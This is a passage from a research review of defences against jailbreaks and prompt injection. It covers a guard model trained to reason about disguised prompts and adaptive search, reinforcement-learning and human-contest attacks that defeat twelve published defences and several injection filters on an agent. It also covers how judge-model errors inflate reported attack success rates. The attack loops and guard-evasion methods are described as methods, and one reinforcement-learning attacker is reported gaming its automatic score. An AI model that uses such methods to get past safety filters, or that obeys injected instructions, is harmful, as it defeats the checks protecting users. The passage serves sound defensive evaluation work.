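Training on 1,000 labelled examples produced most of the improvement, and asking the untrained guard to reason produced none. The analyses raised the share of disguised prompts caught from 84.5% to 92.1%, but the share of alarms on those prompts that were correct fell from 78.9% to 71.0%. On plain prompts, the share caught fell and the share of alarms that were correct rose. Lin and colleagues infer that the guard had learned to recognise disguises and hadn't just become stricter. It also learned to suspect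 innocent text that resembles a disguise, such as a story about a hacking competition.

The analysis adds 50 to 100 tokens to a one-token verdict. Lin and colleagues call this overhead negligible, but the delay could matter to a busy service. All the results come from one training run.

Nobody attacked this guard directly. The JailbreakBench prompts came from attacks on Vicuna, a chat model. Half of the guard's training examples came from the training split of the dataset used for the main test. An attacker who could read the guard's analyses would learn which disguises get past it. For many of the harmful prompts it missed, the analysis described the purpose as educational.

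### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences in a way that most of the work above does not. They describe all their attacks as one loop that proposes candidate texts, scores them, keeps the best and uses those to propose more. Carlini and Wagner's attack fits this description because it uses the gradient to propose candidates and the margin loss to score them.

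In the search attack, one language model proposes rewrites and another rates how close each came to success on a scale of 1 to 10. The reinforcement learning attack updates the weights of the proposing model. The team also ran a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences, but most now failed more than 90% of the time. For two methods that protect a model with carefully arranged prompts, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% on a standard set of attacks to over 95% under the search attack. Three models trained to resist attacks prepared in advance failed on 96% to 100% of attempts. Nasr and colleagues write that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the search for attacks runs inside the training loop, and then only against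 the kind of attack it searches for. Embedding-space training includes such a search, but it covers small changes to embeddings, not rewritten requests.

Four of the defences were filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The agent in this table was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last column shows how often it completed its users' tasks.

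| Filter | Standard attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the attacker still needed less than four times as many queries to get a first success. It also interfered with so much harmless material that the agent completed little more than half as many tasks as before. Prompt Guard had almost no effect on either the attacks or the agent's normal work. Many of the successful texts contained no obvious threat and read like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real instructions.

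The high success rate depends partly on the agent. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and between 49% and 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures. The search attack also received each filter's confidence score, which an operator could withhold. Withholding it would not have stopped the contest's participants, who succeeded hundreds of times against the filters without knowing which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

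Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly. Small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, and gradient attacks are slow and need a lot of tuning. Their own experiments hardly test this view, because they used gradients against only one of the twelve defences. On that defence, GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Earlier evidence from chat models supports their view, since GBDA and ARCA missed most solutions that brute force had already found. But Bassani and Sanchez needed only four optimised tokens to defeat nearly all the guard models they tested. A guard model's two-word verdict is a much simpler target for the gradient than an agent's chain of actions.

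As a group, people were the most successful attackers. In 29 settings attacked by both people and the search program, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. However, this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 settings, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

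Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would have had to fail in most of the chosen settings. These defences work for a limited range of tasks, but they don't depend on a classifier recognising an attack. The team sees a modest role for filters in blocking unsophisticated attackers. Stacking several filters didn't stop the adaptive attacks.

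### Errors in counting successes

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an attack on a chat model succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Combining them didn't help, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict.

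This is less serious for everyday use than it sounds, because the test left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. People labelled only answers that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. But a success rate counts flagged answers, and many of them were harmless. The number is unclear because the paper describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also says that the lowest harm rating was the most common.

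A judge's errors inflate success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a request, may make 10,000 attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags a single answer. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, such an attack would have a 63% chance of a false success. The paper corrects reported rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, so a rate of 80% becomes 40% if half the flagged answers are harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least.

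The correction is approximate. When a judge flags several answers to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than the judge's precision suggests, so *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers before declaring an attack successful. The correction also can't recover successes that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled those answers.

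An attack that optimises against an automatic score can end up exploiting flaws in the score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement learning attacker got high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. For this reason, they checked all their reported attacks by hand.

Judge errors affect some defences' results more than others. Fu and Wang used a judge model to measure success rates before and after training, but training can change a model's style of answering in ways that also change the judge's errors. Sharma et al. and Cunningham et al. used language models to grade answers against a list of expected details, which is stricter than asking whether an answer seems harmful, but still automatic. Tests that measure only whether a filter blocks a prompt don't need a judge, because the filter's verdict is the result.
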